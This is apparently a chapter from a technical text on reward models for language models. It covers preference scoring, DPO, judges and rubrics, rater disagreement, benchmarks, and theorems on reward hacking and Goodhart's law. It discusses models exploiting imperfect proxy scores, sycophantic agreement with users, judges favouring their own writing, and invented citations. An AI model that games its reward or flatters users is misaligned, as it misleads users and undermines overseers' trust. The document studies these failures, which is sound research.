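The sampling methods above need an existing score. A filter for curse words is easy to write, but nobody has written a program that recognises a good summary. For tasks like this, developers train a scoring model on people's judgements and test it on judgements they left out of the training data.

### From comparisons to scores

Raters usually see two outputs for the same prompt and pick the better one. Ziegler and colleagues' *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early study of training on human judgement, first asked for ratings from 1 to 10. A rating can carry more information than a choice, but the researchers found it hard to tell how well the raters were doing.

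Most developers turn choices into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952. If v(y) is the score of output y, the probability that a rater prefers y₁ to y₂ is

P(y₁ over y₂) = exp(v(y₁)) / [exp(v(y₁)) + exp(v(y₂))] = 1 / (1 + exp(−[v(y₁) − v(y₂)])).

The scores come from a neural network, usually a language model with a new final layer that returns a single number. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard loss for fitting it, which is the negative logarithm of the formula's probability for the rater's actual choice.

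Suppose the network scores output b at 1.2 and output a at 0.7. The difference of 0.5 corresponds to a probability of 0.62 that a rater prefers b. The loss is 0.47 if the rater chooses b and 0.97 if the rater chooses a. Each choice of b raises the difference in proportion to 0.38, the model's probability for a, and each choice of a lowers it in proportion to 0.62. If 70 of 100 raters choose b, the updates balance at a difference of log(70/30), or about 0.85.

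Only the difference between the scores enters the formula, so 11.2 and 10.7 would fit the data as well as 1.2 and 0.7. The constant added to the scores can also differ from prompt to prompt. The comparisons therefore don't determine whether a poem with a score of 3 is better than a proof with a score of 2, or the score at which an output becomes acceptable. A rater who picks the less bad of two wrong answers produces the same kind of data as one who picks the better of two excellent answers. Someone who wants to filter outputs by a threshold needs other information to set it.

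The size of a score difference reflects how consistently raters choose, not how much the choice matters to them. If every rater prefers the translation with the comma in the right place, the best-fitting difference is infinite, and only regularisation or early stopping keeps the learned difference finite. If half the raters badly need a change and the other half mildly dislike it, the best-fitting difference is zero.

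Comparisons of whole texts also provide little information about unfinished ones, which matters for methods that steer a draft token by token. In *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation*, Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2025) analyse a method that assumes the opening of a preferred text is itself preferable. In their counterexample, the best text beats a second text, which beats two poor ones that share the best text's opening. That opening wins only one of these three comparisons, so the fitted model prefers the opening of the second-best text. They instead train the model to score each opening by its best possible completion.

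### The reward inside a trained model

Developers can also fit the language model to the comparisons directly, without training a reward model first. Taking logarithms in the formula for the KL-penalised optimum and solving for the reward gives

r(y) = β · log[π\*(y) / π₀(y)] + β · log Z.

The last term is the same for every output to a given prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(y₁ over y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β · {log[π(y₁)/π₀(y₁)] − log[π(y₂)/π₀(y₂)]})).

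Direct preference optimisation (DPO) adjusts the language model π to minimise the log loss of this expression. Rashid and colleagues credit the derivation to Rafailov and colleagues (2023). Training resembles ordinary supervised learning on pairs of texts, but it still needs the reference model's probabilities.

In the running example with β = 1, log[π\*(y)/π₀(y)] is 0.38 for b and −0.62 for a. These values differ by 1, the same as the original rewards for b and a, although neither value equals the original reward. A model trained in this way therefore has an implicit reward that anyone with access to both it and π₀ can compute. *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark for reward models on diverse preferences, includes two DPO-trained chat models and tests them as reward models.

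The two routes have the same optimum, but finite data can lead them to different models. The DPO loss depends only on how the preferred output's ratio compares with the rejected one's. If training halves the probability of the preferred output b and quarters that of the rejected output a, the loss falls even though the model has become less likely to write the preferred output. The freed probability goes to outputs that no rater has seen. Training against a separate reward model scores new outputs as the model produces them, though those scores may be wrong.

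### Judges and rubrics

A developer can also prompt a general language model to act as a judge, either comparing two outputs or rating one. The model needs no new training, but its verdicts can depend on details that should not matter, such as which output comes first. *LegalRewardBench* (2026) therefore shows each pair to a judge in both orders and averages the results.

The judge's instructions often include a rubric, a written list of criteria that makes part of the acceptability function explicit. It can supply the threshold that comparisons lack, because an output can fail a criterion even when it is better than the alternative. But a rubric omits whatever its writer forgot or couldn't put into words, and it rarely specifies how to weigh the criteria against each other.

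*Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) derives rubrics from people's choices. For each pair in a small labelled set, a model writes five explanations of why people preferred one output. A separate step checks whether a judge using each explanation would make the same choice. The system revises explanations that fail and discards those that keep failing, then merges the rest into a single rubric for the task.

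The experiments use images rather than text, but they measure how a rubric affects an otherwise unchanged judge. On one set of text-to-image comparisons, the rubric raised agreement with human choices from 57.6 to 62.7 per cent for a small model, Qwen3-VL-8B, and from 75.1 to 78.9 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Evidently, the judges had disagreed with people partly because they weren't applying the criteria that people used. Even with the rubric, Gemini 3.1 Pro disagreed with the human choice about a fifth of the time.

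### How far people agree

A reward model can only be as clear as the judgements it learns from. Two people choosing at random between two options would agree half the time. In a footnote, Korbak and colleagues report that annotators agreed with each other 68 per cent of the time in Stiennon and colleagues (2020) and 72 per cent in Ouyang and colleagues (2022). Annotators agreed with researchers 77 per cent of the time in Stiennon and colleagues and 63 per cent in Bai and colleagues (2022), according to the same footnote.

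*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon et al., 2020) shows how much these figures depend on what people compare. Averaged over the reward model's training data, labellers agreed with researchers 73 per cent of the time (±3 points). The paper's headline comparison uses summaries from a single model, which may explain the higher figure that Korbak and colleagues quote. The researchers agreed with one another about 65 per cent of the time on the hardest pairs and 80 per cent on the easiest. Where they had discussed the comparisons, they agreed about 95 per cent of the time, which suggests that many disagreements arose because one person had overlooked something, not because their tastes differed.

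People also disagree with themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of chatbots that remember their users, ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same response 68.0 per cent of the time. When they had first called one response only slightly better, they made the same choice in 17 of 29 cases (58.6 per cent). The sample is small, but participants agreed with their own earlier choices no more often than different annotators agreed with each other in the early studies. At least some of the disagreement between people must therefore come from individuals being inconsistent.

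Raters seem to agree more when the question is clearer. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people choosing the more persuasive of two arguments agreed only 56.0 per cent of the time. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), people judging whether a chatbot's reply violated a particular written rule agreed 88.9 per cent of the time. Their Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.76. The tasks differ in more than their wording, so the contrast doesn't show that a rubric would make people agree about persuasion. Raters who agree that a reply breaks a rule may also disagree about whether they would want to receive it.

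Model judges seem to agree with people about as often as people agree with each other. On the *EUDAIMONIA* rule violations, the judge matched individual people 86.7 per cent of the time. On persuasiveness, it matched the majority vote 72.0 per cent of the time. This isn't directly comparable with the 56.0 per cent agreement between pairs of people, because a majority vote averages out individual quirks. The average majority contained 65.2 per cent of the raters, so the judge predicted the majority somewhat better than a typical rater did.

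Agreement among model judges is weaker evidence than agreement with people. *TaP* (2025) compared preferences on 300 prompts and found that models agreed with one another more than 90 per cent of the time, well above the rate for people. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) also found that models agreed with one another more than with people when judging persuasion. Models with similar training can make the same mistake, so a panel of them may return a confident verdict that few people would accept. Models can also disagree with one another. *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025) reported a mean kappa of only 0.118 among three judges with identical prompts.

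Disagreement between raters limits how accurate any reward model can be. Suppose two raters agree on 68 per cent of comparisons. A model that always predicted the majority's choice would match a single rater between 68 and 80 per cent of the time. The figure would be 80 per cent if raters split four to one on every pair, and 68 per cent if they were unanimous on some pairs and evenly divided on the rest. A reward model that matches 73 per cent of held-out human choices may therefore be close to the best possible.

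### What one score does with disagreement

The Bradley–Terry model treats disagreement between raters as noise around a single shared score. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, work out what the fitted score represents when the disagreement has other causes. They use the term hidden context for anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the rater is or which instructions the rater received. They prove that if raters compare all pairs equally often, the fitted scores rank outputs by Borda count, a measure from voting theory that here equals an output's average probability of winning a comparison with another output.

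This is because minimizing the log loss makes each output's predicted wins add up to its observed wins, so an output that wins more often in total must have a higher score.

This ranking can contradict the majority's preference. Suppose 60 per cent of raters like a short summary best, then a medium one, then a long one, while the other 40 per cent prefer medium, then long, then short. The short summary beats each of the others 60 per cent of the time, so its Borda count is 0.6. The medium summary beats the short one 40 per cent of the time and the long one always, so its Borda count is 0.7. The reward model therefore ranks the medium summary first, although most raters prefer the short one. If the developer had left out the long summary, the short one would have come first. The ranking thus depends on which outputs were compared, which often depends on which models the developer had available.

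Raters who understand this have a reason to misreport their preferences. If the 60 per cent pretended to prefer the long summary to the medium one, the medium summary's count would fall to 0.4 and the short summary would win.

Comparisons also don't record how strongly each person prefers an answer. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose customers mostly come from high-income families. Suppose information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, slightly annoys 80 per cent of users, who each lose 1 unit of utility, while the other 20 per cent each gain 10. Including the information is worth 1.2 units per user on average, but an answer that includes it loses 80 per cent of comparisons, so the reward model scores that answer 1.39 below one without it.

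The comparisons would look the same if the low-income students barely cared. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, for this reason, no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. They also prove that if the hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every output, the fitted ranking matches the ranking by average benefit. That assumption fits carelessness better than differences in income. Giving less weight to strong preferences can also be an advantage, since some people have extreme preferences that a developer would not want to serve.

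Optimisation with a weak KL penalty then turns a majority preference into near-unanimity. In the earlier example, 70 per cent of users wanted a formal biographical note and 30 per cent a playful one, which gives a score difference of log(7/3). If the reference model finds the two equally probable, the optimal policy at β = 1 writes formal notes 70 per cent of the time. At β = 0.1, formal notes are nearly 4,800 times as probable as playful ones. The reward model predicts the raters correctly in both cases, but at β = 0.1 almost nobody in the minority gets the note they wanted.

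Siththaranjan and colleagues tested for hidden context in a dataset where raters had judged half the comparisons on helpfulness and half on harmlessness. They trained one reward model on each half and a third on the whole dataset, without labels showing which instructions the raters had followed. They then gave each model pairs of replies to jailbreak prompts, requests worded to get past a chatbot's safeguards.

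| Training comparisons | Prefers the harmful reply (%) | Matches held-out helpfulness choices (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 52.4 | 72.6 |
| Harmlessness | 3.7 | 49.5 |
| Both | 25.1 | 68.2 |

The pooled model did fairly well on ordinary requests but preferred the harmful reply a quarter of the time, since a harmful reply is often the more helpful one. The proposed remedy is to predict a distribution of scores for each output instead of a single number. A wide distribution suggests that raters' choices depend on information the model doesn't have. Ranking replies by a score near the bottom of this distribution reduced how often one version of the method preferred the harmful reply from 32.1 to 13.4 per cent, with no loss of accuracy on helpfulness. This deliberately pessimistic rule suits cases where one group's objection should count as a veto. It is much less suitable for choosing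 between formal and playful notes.

More capable models have not removed the problem. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether scores match particular users' preferences, and the best model tested, Gemini-3-Flash, scored no higher than 76 per cent in any domain. Models given no user profile still did better than chance, which the paper attributes to partial overlap between personal and general preferences.

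### Held-out tests and the biases they miss

Malik and colleagues built RewardBench 2 from 1,865 prompts in six domains. In five of the domains, a reward model has to score one correct output above three incorrect ones, so random guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time. They tested more than 100 reward models and judges in 2025. Models that led the original RewardBench scored 20 or more points lower on the new test.

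| Domain | Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B (reward model) | Gemini 2.5 Pro (judge) |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 84.6 | 75.5 |
| Precise instructions | 66.3 | 61.9 |
| Mathematics | 77.6 | 89.8 |
| Safety | 96.7 | 88.1 |
| Staying on topic | 98.4 | 80.5 |
| Ties | 81.2 | 81.1 |
| Average | 84.1 | 79.5 |

The Skywork model had the highest average, with only eight billion parameters. It did worst on instructions whose results a program can check exactly, such as answering without the letter u. Gemini was much better at mathematics, probably because judging a solution partly requires solving the problem.

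The Ties domain uses questions with several equally good answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. To do well, a model has to score every correct answer above every incorrect one, and the gap between the two groups has to exceed the spread among correct answers. An arbitrary preference for "red" over "green" would not lower accuracy in an ordinary test, but optimisation with a small β would remove "green" almost completely.

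RewardBench 2 mostly tests correctness rather than preference. Its labels come from programs that check answers, majority votes among sampled answers, agreement between two model judges, and manual review. Human disagreement therefore doesn't limit the highest achievable score, but a high score shows agreement with a constructed standard rather than with what users would choose.

Tests on human preferences have a different weakness, which is that they give higher scores to models that share the raters' biases. If raters tend to choose the longer of two equally good answers, a reward model that has learned to favour length will match more of their held-out choices than one that gives length no weight. *Methodological reflections for AI alignment research using human feedback* (2023) raises this concern about early work on summarisation, where raters may have rewarded completeness without considering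 how well a summary compressed its source. One early system copied large parts of the original. The paper recommends checking whether word counts correlate with ratings.

Learned scores can also favour agreement with the user, since a rater may prefer an answer that shares their opinion. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in 2025 because the model agreed with users excessively. Language models used as judges also favour familiar phrasing. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) found that language models recognise and favour their own writing when they evaluate texts.

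A small bias in the data can have a large effect. Suppose raters choose the longer of two equally good answers 55 per cent of the time. The fitted scores then differ by 0.20, which is hard to notice in a test of accuracy. Malik and colleagues use β = 0.05 in their training experiments. At that setting, if the reference model gives the two answers equal probability, the optimum makes the longer one 55 times as probable as the shorter.

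Some of a reward model's biases come from the language model it is built on. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) traced differences in values among leading open reward models to their base models, which came from the Llama and Gemma families. More preference data of the same kind may not remove such differences, and general benchmarks don't reliably reveal them. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) found that reward models that rank higher on RewardBench don't always have less social bias. *RM-Bench* (2024) looks for shallower preferences by testing whether reward models can detect subtle errors and whether style affects their scores.

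### Whether accuracy predicts a better model

Developers use these benchmarks to choose a reward model, so the scores should predict how well a system works with that model, and they do for best-of-N sampling. Malik and colleagues generated 16 answers to each prompt from seven other benchmarks and used each of 113 reward models to select one. The reward models' average scores on RewardBench 2 had a correlation of 0.87 with their average results on the other benchmarks.

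Benchmark scores were less useful for predicting the results of training. The researchers trained one language model against 17 different reward models, using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement-learning method. Low-scoring reward models gave poor results, but those that scored between 49.8 and 68.5 on the benchmark all led to about the same quality, close to the 60.3 points that direct preference optimisation (DPO) reached from a starting score of 54.1. Reward models built on a different line of language models from the one being trained often failed to improve it, even when they ranked near the top of the benchmark.

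Other studies found weak or negative relations. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reported that among the best reward models, those with higher scores on the original RewardBench tended to produce worse results after training. In *R-Align* (2026), the correlation between a judge's accuracy and the quality of models trained on its verdicts was between 0.22 and 0.38 on three benchmarks, including RewardBench 2. A stricter score, based on the judge's reasoning as well as its verdicts, had a correlation of 0.947 on one of these benchmarks. The comparison included judges that the researchers had themselves trained to reason well, which may have inflated that figure.

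*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation. A reward model's accuracy depends only on how it ranks outputs, but training also depends on how far apart its scores are for the outputs the language model is likely to write. If a reward model ranks every text correctly but gives nearly equal scores to all the likely ones, the language model learns very slowly. The paper proves that the time needed to raise the true reward by a given amount grows at least as fast as the variance of these scores to the power −1/3. Cutting the variance to a thousandth makes this minimum time ten times as long.

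Best-of-N doesn't have this problem because it uses only the ranking. Razin and colleagues note that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-N. This fits the much higher correlation that Malik and colleagues found with that method.

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues used a large reward model as the true reward and trained several smaller ones to imitate it. They also made a reward model with perfect accuracy and low variance by shrinking the gaps between the true scores without changing their order. With rewards normalised to a common scale, training on this perfectly accurate model raised the true reward much more slowly than training on models that ranked only about two-thirds of pairs correctly. For the first couple of epochs (passes through the training prompts), an imperfect reward model worked better than the true reward itself.

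After one epoch, the gain in true reward correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and at −0.28 with accuracy on the language model's own outputs. The negative figure partly reflects the artificial reward model, and Razin and colleagues warn that the sign can change with the set of models. Accuracy still mattered. The average of variance and accuracy was the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.94, and in longer training with less accurate reward models, the true reward levelled off sooner and could start to fall.

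They also prove that which of two reward models is better can depend on the language model. In experiments with four public reward models, the ranking also changed from one language model to another. One reward model produced the greatest variance and the largest rise in its own score for every language model, but it was too inaccurate to produce the highest true reward.

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) shows that some reward model errors help training. If a language model often writes mediocre answers and rarely writes excellent ones, training reinforces the mediocre answers faster because they are more frequent, and the model can stall at writing mostly those. A reward model that wrongly gives the mediocre answers a low score prevents this. Other errors do little harm, such as a wrong score for an output that the language model almost never writes.

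They used this analysis to revise the accuracy measure. The new version does not penalize a mistaken ranking when every rejected output still scores below the language model's average, because training will not usually reinforce such an output. They tested it with 13 reward models and four language models, again using a large reward model as the true reward. The revised measure usually predicted the gain from training better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with that gain stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

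### Accuracy before optimisation

All of these accuracy figures come from outputs that nobody has yet optimised against the score. Merely changing which model wrote the outputs can reverse a ranking. Razin and colleagues trained one reward model only on comparisons from an existing dataset and another only on outputs from the language model they planned to train. On pairs from the existing dataset, the first was right 76.2 per cent of the time and the second 63.0 per cent. On pairs from the language model, the first was right 58.7 per cent of the time and the second 66.0 per cent. A developer who relied on the dataset would have picked the less accurate reward model for that language model, even before training had changed its outputs.

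Optimisation makes the mismatch worse because it selects outputs with high scores, including those scored high by mistake. Suppose one output in a thousand is bad but has a feature that gives it a higher score than any good output, and the reward model is otherwise perfect. In a test on random pairs, about 0.2 per cent of pairs contain such an output, so the reward model's accuracy is about 99.8 per cent. Best-of-16 returns a bad output 1.6 per cent of the time, and best-of-1,000 returns one 63 per cent of the time. A larger held-out test on random pairs would only give a more precise estimate of the 99.8 per cent accuracy.

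## Proofs: what follows from optimising an imperfect score

Suppose the user still accepts b and c and rejects a and d, but the developer optimises a proxy that scores a at 0, b and c at 1, and d at 2. The proxy correctly ranks a below b and c but wrongly ranks d above them. It scores the acceptable text higher in 80 per cent of random pairs from the reference model that contain one acceptable and one unacceptable text. That is slightly better than the reward models above did on held-out human choices.

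The KL-penalised optimum multiplies each text's reference probability by exp(r/β). Writing t for exp(1/β), the weights of the four texts are 0.4, 0.3t, 0.2t and 0.1t², so the probability of an acceptable output is

0.5t / (0.4 + 0.5t + 0.1t²).

At β = 1, for example, t is 2.72 and the weights are 0.40, 0.82, 0.54 and 0.74. These add up to 2.50, and the weights of b and c add up to 1.36, so b and c together have a share of 1.36/2.50 = 0.54.

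| β | t | Average proxy score | Probability of an acceptable output |
|---|---|---|---|
| No optimisation | 1 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1.65 | 0.91 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 2.72 | 1.14 | 0.54 |
| 0.5 | 7.39 | 1.53 | 0.39 |
| 0.2 | 148 | 1.97 | 0.03 |

The proxy score increases with each row of the table. The probability of an acceptable output peaks at 0.556, where t = 2 and β is about 1.44, and falls back to 0.50 at t = 4, where β is about 0.72. At smaller values of β, the user would be better off with the untrained model. As β approaches zero, the probability of d approaches 1.

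When β is large, optimisation changes the average true reward by roughly 1/β times the covariance of the proxy and the true reward under the reference model, which is 0.15 here. So any proxy that correlates positively with the true reward on the reference model's own texts gives an early gain. But this correlation, like accuracy on held-out pairs, is a poor guide to what happens under heavy optimisation.

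Best-of-N behaves similarly. It returns d whenever d appears among the draws, and it returns a only if every draw is a, so its output is acceptable with probability 0.9ᴺ − 0.4ᴺ. This is 0.665 at N = 3, 0.63 at N = 4 (compared with 0.94 for a perfect score), 0.48 at N = 7 and 0.19 at N = 16.

### Four ways a proxy and a goal come apart

The example assumes that the proxy overrates d but doesn't give a reason. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2019) sort the possible reasons into four mechanisms. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people make it a target.

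In the regressional case, the proxy equals the goal plus noise, so selecting for a high proxy score also selects for positive noise. Suppose the quality of translations and the noise in their scores are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 1. The best-scoring translation out of 100 scores about 3.5 above average, but its quality is only about 1.8 above average. Quality still rises with N, so this mechanism alone doesn't produce the fall in the table.

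Extremal failures do produce it. In these failures, the proxy tracks the goal over the ordinary range but not beyond it. A learned preference for length can fail this way. Among summaries of 50 to 200 words, the longer ones may well be better because they leave out less, but a developer who optimises hard for length gets summaries as long as the original document.

The causal case concerns features that accompany quality without causing it. Careful writers tend to cite sources, so answers with citations are more often accurate. Training a model to add citations does not necessarily make its answers more accurate, and the model may invent the citations.

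Adversarial failures involve someone else with a different goal. If a publisher uses a public automatic metric to choose between translation suppliers, a supplier can train its system on that metric and win the contract with translations that readers like less. The metric may have worked well until the suppliers learned about it.

These mechanisms overlap in practice, but they need different remedies. For example, averaging several noisy ratings reduces the regressional loss but does not reduce invented citations.

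### Proxies that can never mislead

One might hope to find a proxy that is simpler than the true reward but never points the wrong way. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, made this precise. Let J₁(π) and J₂(π) be a generator's average scores under two reward functions. The pair is hackable on a set of generators if the set contains some π and π′ with

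J₁(π) > J₁(π′) and J₂(π′) > J₂(π).

If no such pair of generators exists, the reward functions are unhackable. An unhackable proxy may give two generators the same score when the true reward ranks one above the other, but it never ranks the worse one higher.

A proxy can rank every text correctly and still rank generators wrongly. The graded scores from earlier were 0.2 for a, 0.9 for b, 0.8 for c and 0.1 for d. A proxy that differs only in scoring c at 0.5 still puts the four texts in the right order. A generator that always returns c has a true average of 0.8 and a proxy average of 0.5. A generator that returns a half the time and b half the time averages 0.55 on both. The proxy therefore scores the second generator higher, although the user would much prefer the first.

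Skalse and colleagues proved that this problem is general. Suppose the set of generators contains an open set, meaning that at least one generator can be changed in any way, by a small enough amount, without leaving the set. Then two reward functions can be unhackable only if they rank all the generators identically or one of them gives every generator the same score. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) derives the same theorem with a geometric argument. Each reward function's average has a direction in which it rises fastest. Unless the two directions are the same, some small change raises one average and lowers the other, and the generators before and after that change are the pair that the definition of hackability requires.

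For a system that writes one text per prompt, a proxy ranks all generators in the same order as the true reward only if it equals the true reward multiplied by a positive constant, plus another constant. To build such a proxy, the developer would have to know how much better b is than c relative to how much better c is than a, which is much the same information needed to specify the target distribution.

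Unhackable proxies are easier to find when the set of generators is finite. If a developer is choosing only between "always a", "always b" and "always c", the proxy above is safe. Skalse and colleagues proved that for any finite set and any true reward, there is an unhackable proxy that draws some distinctions and still isn't equivalent to the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* corrects a gap in that theorem by adding the condition that the generators must not all lie on one line, as they would if each were a mixture of the same two systems in different proportions. Along a line, an average reward can only rise, fall or stay constant, so two rewards that both change must rank every pair of generators either in the same order or in opposite orders.

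We can learn little about a real language model from either theorem. The proofs assume finitely many states and actions, which holds for texts of limited length if a state is the text so far and an action is the next token. But there are vastly more texts of 500 tokens than a network has parameters, so the distributions the network can reach form a set of lower dimension than the set of all possible distributions. Such a set contains no open set, so the impossibility theorem strictly does not apply. The existence theorem probably does, because computers store parameters with finite precision and the network can therefore express only finitely many distributions. However, the theorem doesn't show how to find the safe proxy or that this proxy would make the distinctions users care about.

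Any reversal also counts under the definition, however small it is and however unlikely it is to occur in training. The proxy in the opening example is hackable, but using it at β = 2 is still better than not using it.

### Errors with heavy tails

Developers rely on the KL penalty to keep a system away from the texts where a reward model is most wrong. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that the penalty can fail completely when the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, which roughly means that the probability of an error falls more slowly than exponentially as the error gets larger.

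A KL penalty grows only with the logarithm of a text's improbability under the reference model. Suppose that under this model the proxy score exceeds any large number s with probability 1/s², because of errors unrelated to quality. Texts with scores above a million then have a total probability of 10⁻¹². If a generator produces such texts 0.1 per cent of the time and otherwise behaves like the reference model, its KL divergence from that model is only about 0.02, but its average proxy score is higher by at least 1,000 or so. Users would hardly notice, since 99.9 per cent of the outputs are unchanged.

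Using more extreme texts can make the average score arbitrarily large while keeping the KL divergence arbitrarily small. The penalised objective therefore has no maximum for any β, and the normalising sum Z in the closed-form solution derived earlier is infinite.

If the scores are instead normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the optimum raises the average score by σ²/β at a KL divergence of σ²/(2β²), so the gain is σ√(2 · KL). A divergence of 0.02 then raises the average by only a fifth of a standard deviation. This would also explain why average reward rose with the square root of the KL divergence in the training runs of Bai and colleagues, a pattern the Bayesian account left unexplained.

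Kwa and colleagues also proved that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, the true reward keeps rising as the developer relaxes the penalty. Independence matters because when a score is the sum of quality and error, exp(score/β) is the product of exp(quality/β) and exp(error/β). If the two parts are independent, the quality of the outputs is exactly what it would have been if the developer had optimised quality itself at the same β. In the four-output example, no error is larger than 2, but the one overrated text is a bad one, so the errors are not independent of quality and the outcome is still as bad as possible.

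They then searched for texts with extreme scores under existing reward models and found results consistent with light tails. A real reward model's scores are bounded in any case, so Z is finite. But a scoring error can still give a rare text far too much weight. A text with reference probability p that scores g above the rest gets about as much weight as everything else combined when g = β · log(1/p). For a one-in-a-million text at β = 0.05, an error of about 0.7 is enough.

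### Correlation and the worst case

The chi-squared divergence, χ², penalises producing texts that are rare under the reference model much more heavily than the KL divergence does. It is the average, over texts from the reference model, of (π(y)/π₀(y) − 1)². For the generator that produced extreme texts 0.1 per cent of the time, the KL divergence is 0.02, but χ² is about a million.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan's *Correlated Proxies* (2025) uses this divergence to define reward hacking by comparing a system with the reference model it started from. As Liu, Sun and Zheng restate it in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), a proxy is acceptable if it has a positive correlation ρ with the true reward on the reference model's behaviour. Reward hacking occurs when a system optimised for such a proxy earns less true reward than the reference model. By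 this definition, the opening example counts as reward hacking only when β falls below 0.72. The definition of Skalse and colleagues applies to the proxy itself, however it is used.

A correlation also gives a guarantee, which takes three steps to derive. First, rescale both rewards to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference model. The true reward then equals

ρ · proxy + √(1 − ρ²) · e,

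where e is a remainder with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 that is uncorrelated with the proxy. Next, let m be the new generator's average proxy score on this scale. A standard inequality, Cauchy–Schwarz, implies that the new generator's average of e can't be below −√(χ² − m²). Combining the two, the change in true reward, in standard deviations, is at least

ρm − √(1 − ρ²) · √(χ² − m²).

Liu and colleagues also reach this expression, but they start with an adversary who may choose any true reward with the given correlation and look for the policy that does best against that choice. The adversary's problem has an exact solution, so the search reduces to maximising the bound. The earlier method of Laidlaw and colleagues, occupancy-regularised policy optimisation (ORPO), maximises the proxy minus a multiple of √χ². This objective has a similar form but a weaker guarantee against an adversarially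 chosen reward.

In the four-output example, ρ is 0.47, and the bound equals the actual change in the probability of an acceptable output at every β. That probability rises by 0.044 at β = 1 and falls by 0.113 at β = 0.5. The example is therefore the worst case that its correlation allows. The robust policy, which maximises the bound, returns b or c 71 per cent of the time and d 29 per cent of the time. No KL-penalised optimum in this example returns b or c more than 56 per cent of the time. Exponential weighting at β = 1.44 doubles the reference model's ratio of d to b but still returns a 22 per cent of the time. The robust policy also doubles that ratio, but it never returns a.

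Liu and colleagues report higher worst-case returns than ORPO's in five reinforcement-learning environments. A developer who wants the guarantee has to know ρ, or at least a lower bound on it, which requires measuring the true reward on a sample of the reference model's outputs. For text, this measurement again depends on human raters, who disagree with one another.

The guarantee also weakens quickly as a system moves away from its reference model. A generator that always returns a text with a reference probability of one in a million has a √χ² of about 1,000, so the bound permits a huge loss unless the correlation is almost perfect. Proofs of hard theorems are this kind of text, so the method can't certify a system that has learned to write them, even if every proof is correct.

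### Whether best-of-N is optimal

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) found best-of-N suboptimal in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, while Sriraman and Block (2026) found it optimal once N is tuned in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*. The results don't contradict each other mathematically, because the two papers use different assumptions about what the user wants and different measures of the reward model's error.

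Huang and colleagues take the goal to be a high average true reward. They measure the reward model's error by ε², the average squared difference between its reward and the true reward on the reference model's outputs. Their coefficient C measures how far the reference model π₀ is from a good generator π⁺. It is the average of π⁺(y)/π₀(y) over the outputs of π⁺, so it is large when π₀ is much less likely than π⁺ to produce those outputs.

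They prove that for every selection method there is a case in which it falls short of the good generator by at least ¼√(C · ε²). To see why, suppose the good generator writes texts that the reference model produces 1 per cent of the time, so that C is 100. A reward model that is wrong by 0.5 on all of those texts and exactly right on the rest has a root-mean-square error, ε, of only 0.05. More sampling cannot reveal the mistake, because the reward model is the only source of information about quality. The bound here is 0.125.

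Huang and colleagues bound the loss of best-of-N by the sum of two terms, ignoring constants and logarithms. The first, about C/N, shrinks as N grows because more draws are more likely to include a good text. The second, √(N · ε²), grows with N because best-of-N can make a text up to N times as probable as it was, including a text that the reward model overrates. Choosing N to balance the two terms gives a guaranteed loss of about (C · ε²)^(1/3). If the reward model's error ε falls to a thousandth of its value, this guaranteed loss falls to a hundredth, whereas the lower bound falls to a thousandth. Huang and colleagues prove that no choice of N closes this gap in general.

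Their alternative, inference-time pessimism, aims at the optimum of the reward minus a chi-squared penalty. This optimum weights each text by

π₀(y) · max(0, (score − λ)/β),

with λ chosen so that the weights sum to 1. The method draws N texts, uses them to estimate λ, and then accepts each text with a probability proportional to its weight divided by π₀(y). The weight rises in a straight line with the score where the KL optimum has an exponential. With a well-chosen β, the method matches the lower bound up to a constant factor, and for any fixed β, a larger N never pushes its performance below a guaranteed level. Huang and colleagues note that the KL optimum can miss the bound at every β. Sampling from it by rejection can also take a number of draws that is exponential in 1/β, whereas pessimism needs a number roughly proportional to 1/β.

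They tested both methods on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where the true reward is whether the final answer is correct. They generated 20,000 answers to each problem and repeatedly drew subsets of them. The table gives the percentage change in accuracy compared with unselected answers from the language model Phi-3-Mini, with margins of about one point.

| Reward model (parameters) | Best-of-8,192 | Pessimism with the best β |
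|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4 billion) | −5.6 | +0.9 |
| Gemma-RM (2 billion) | +4.1 | +5.6 |
| Llama-RM (3 billion) | +12.1 | +12.0 |
| ARMO-RM (7 billion) | +13.1 | +12.4 |

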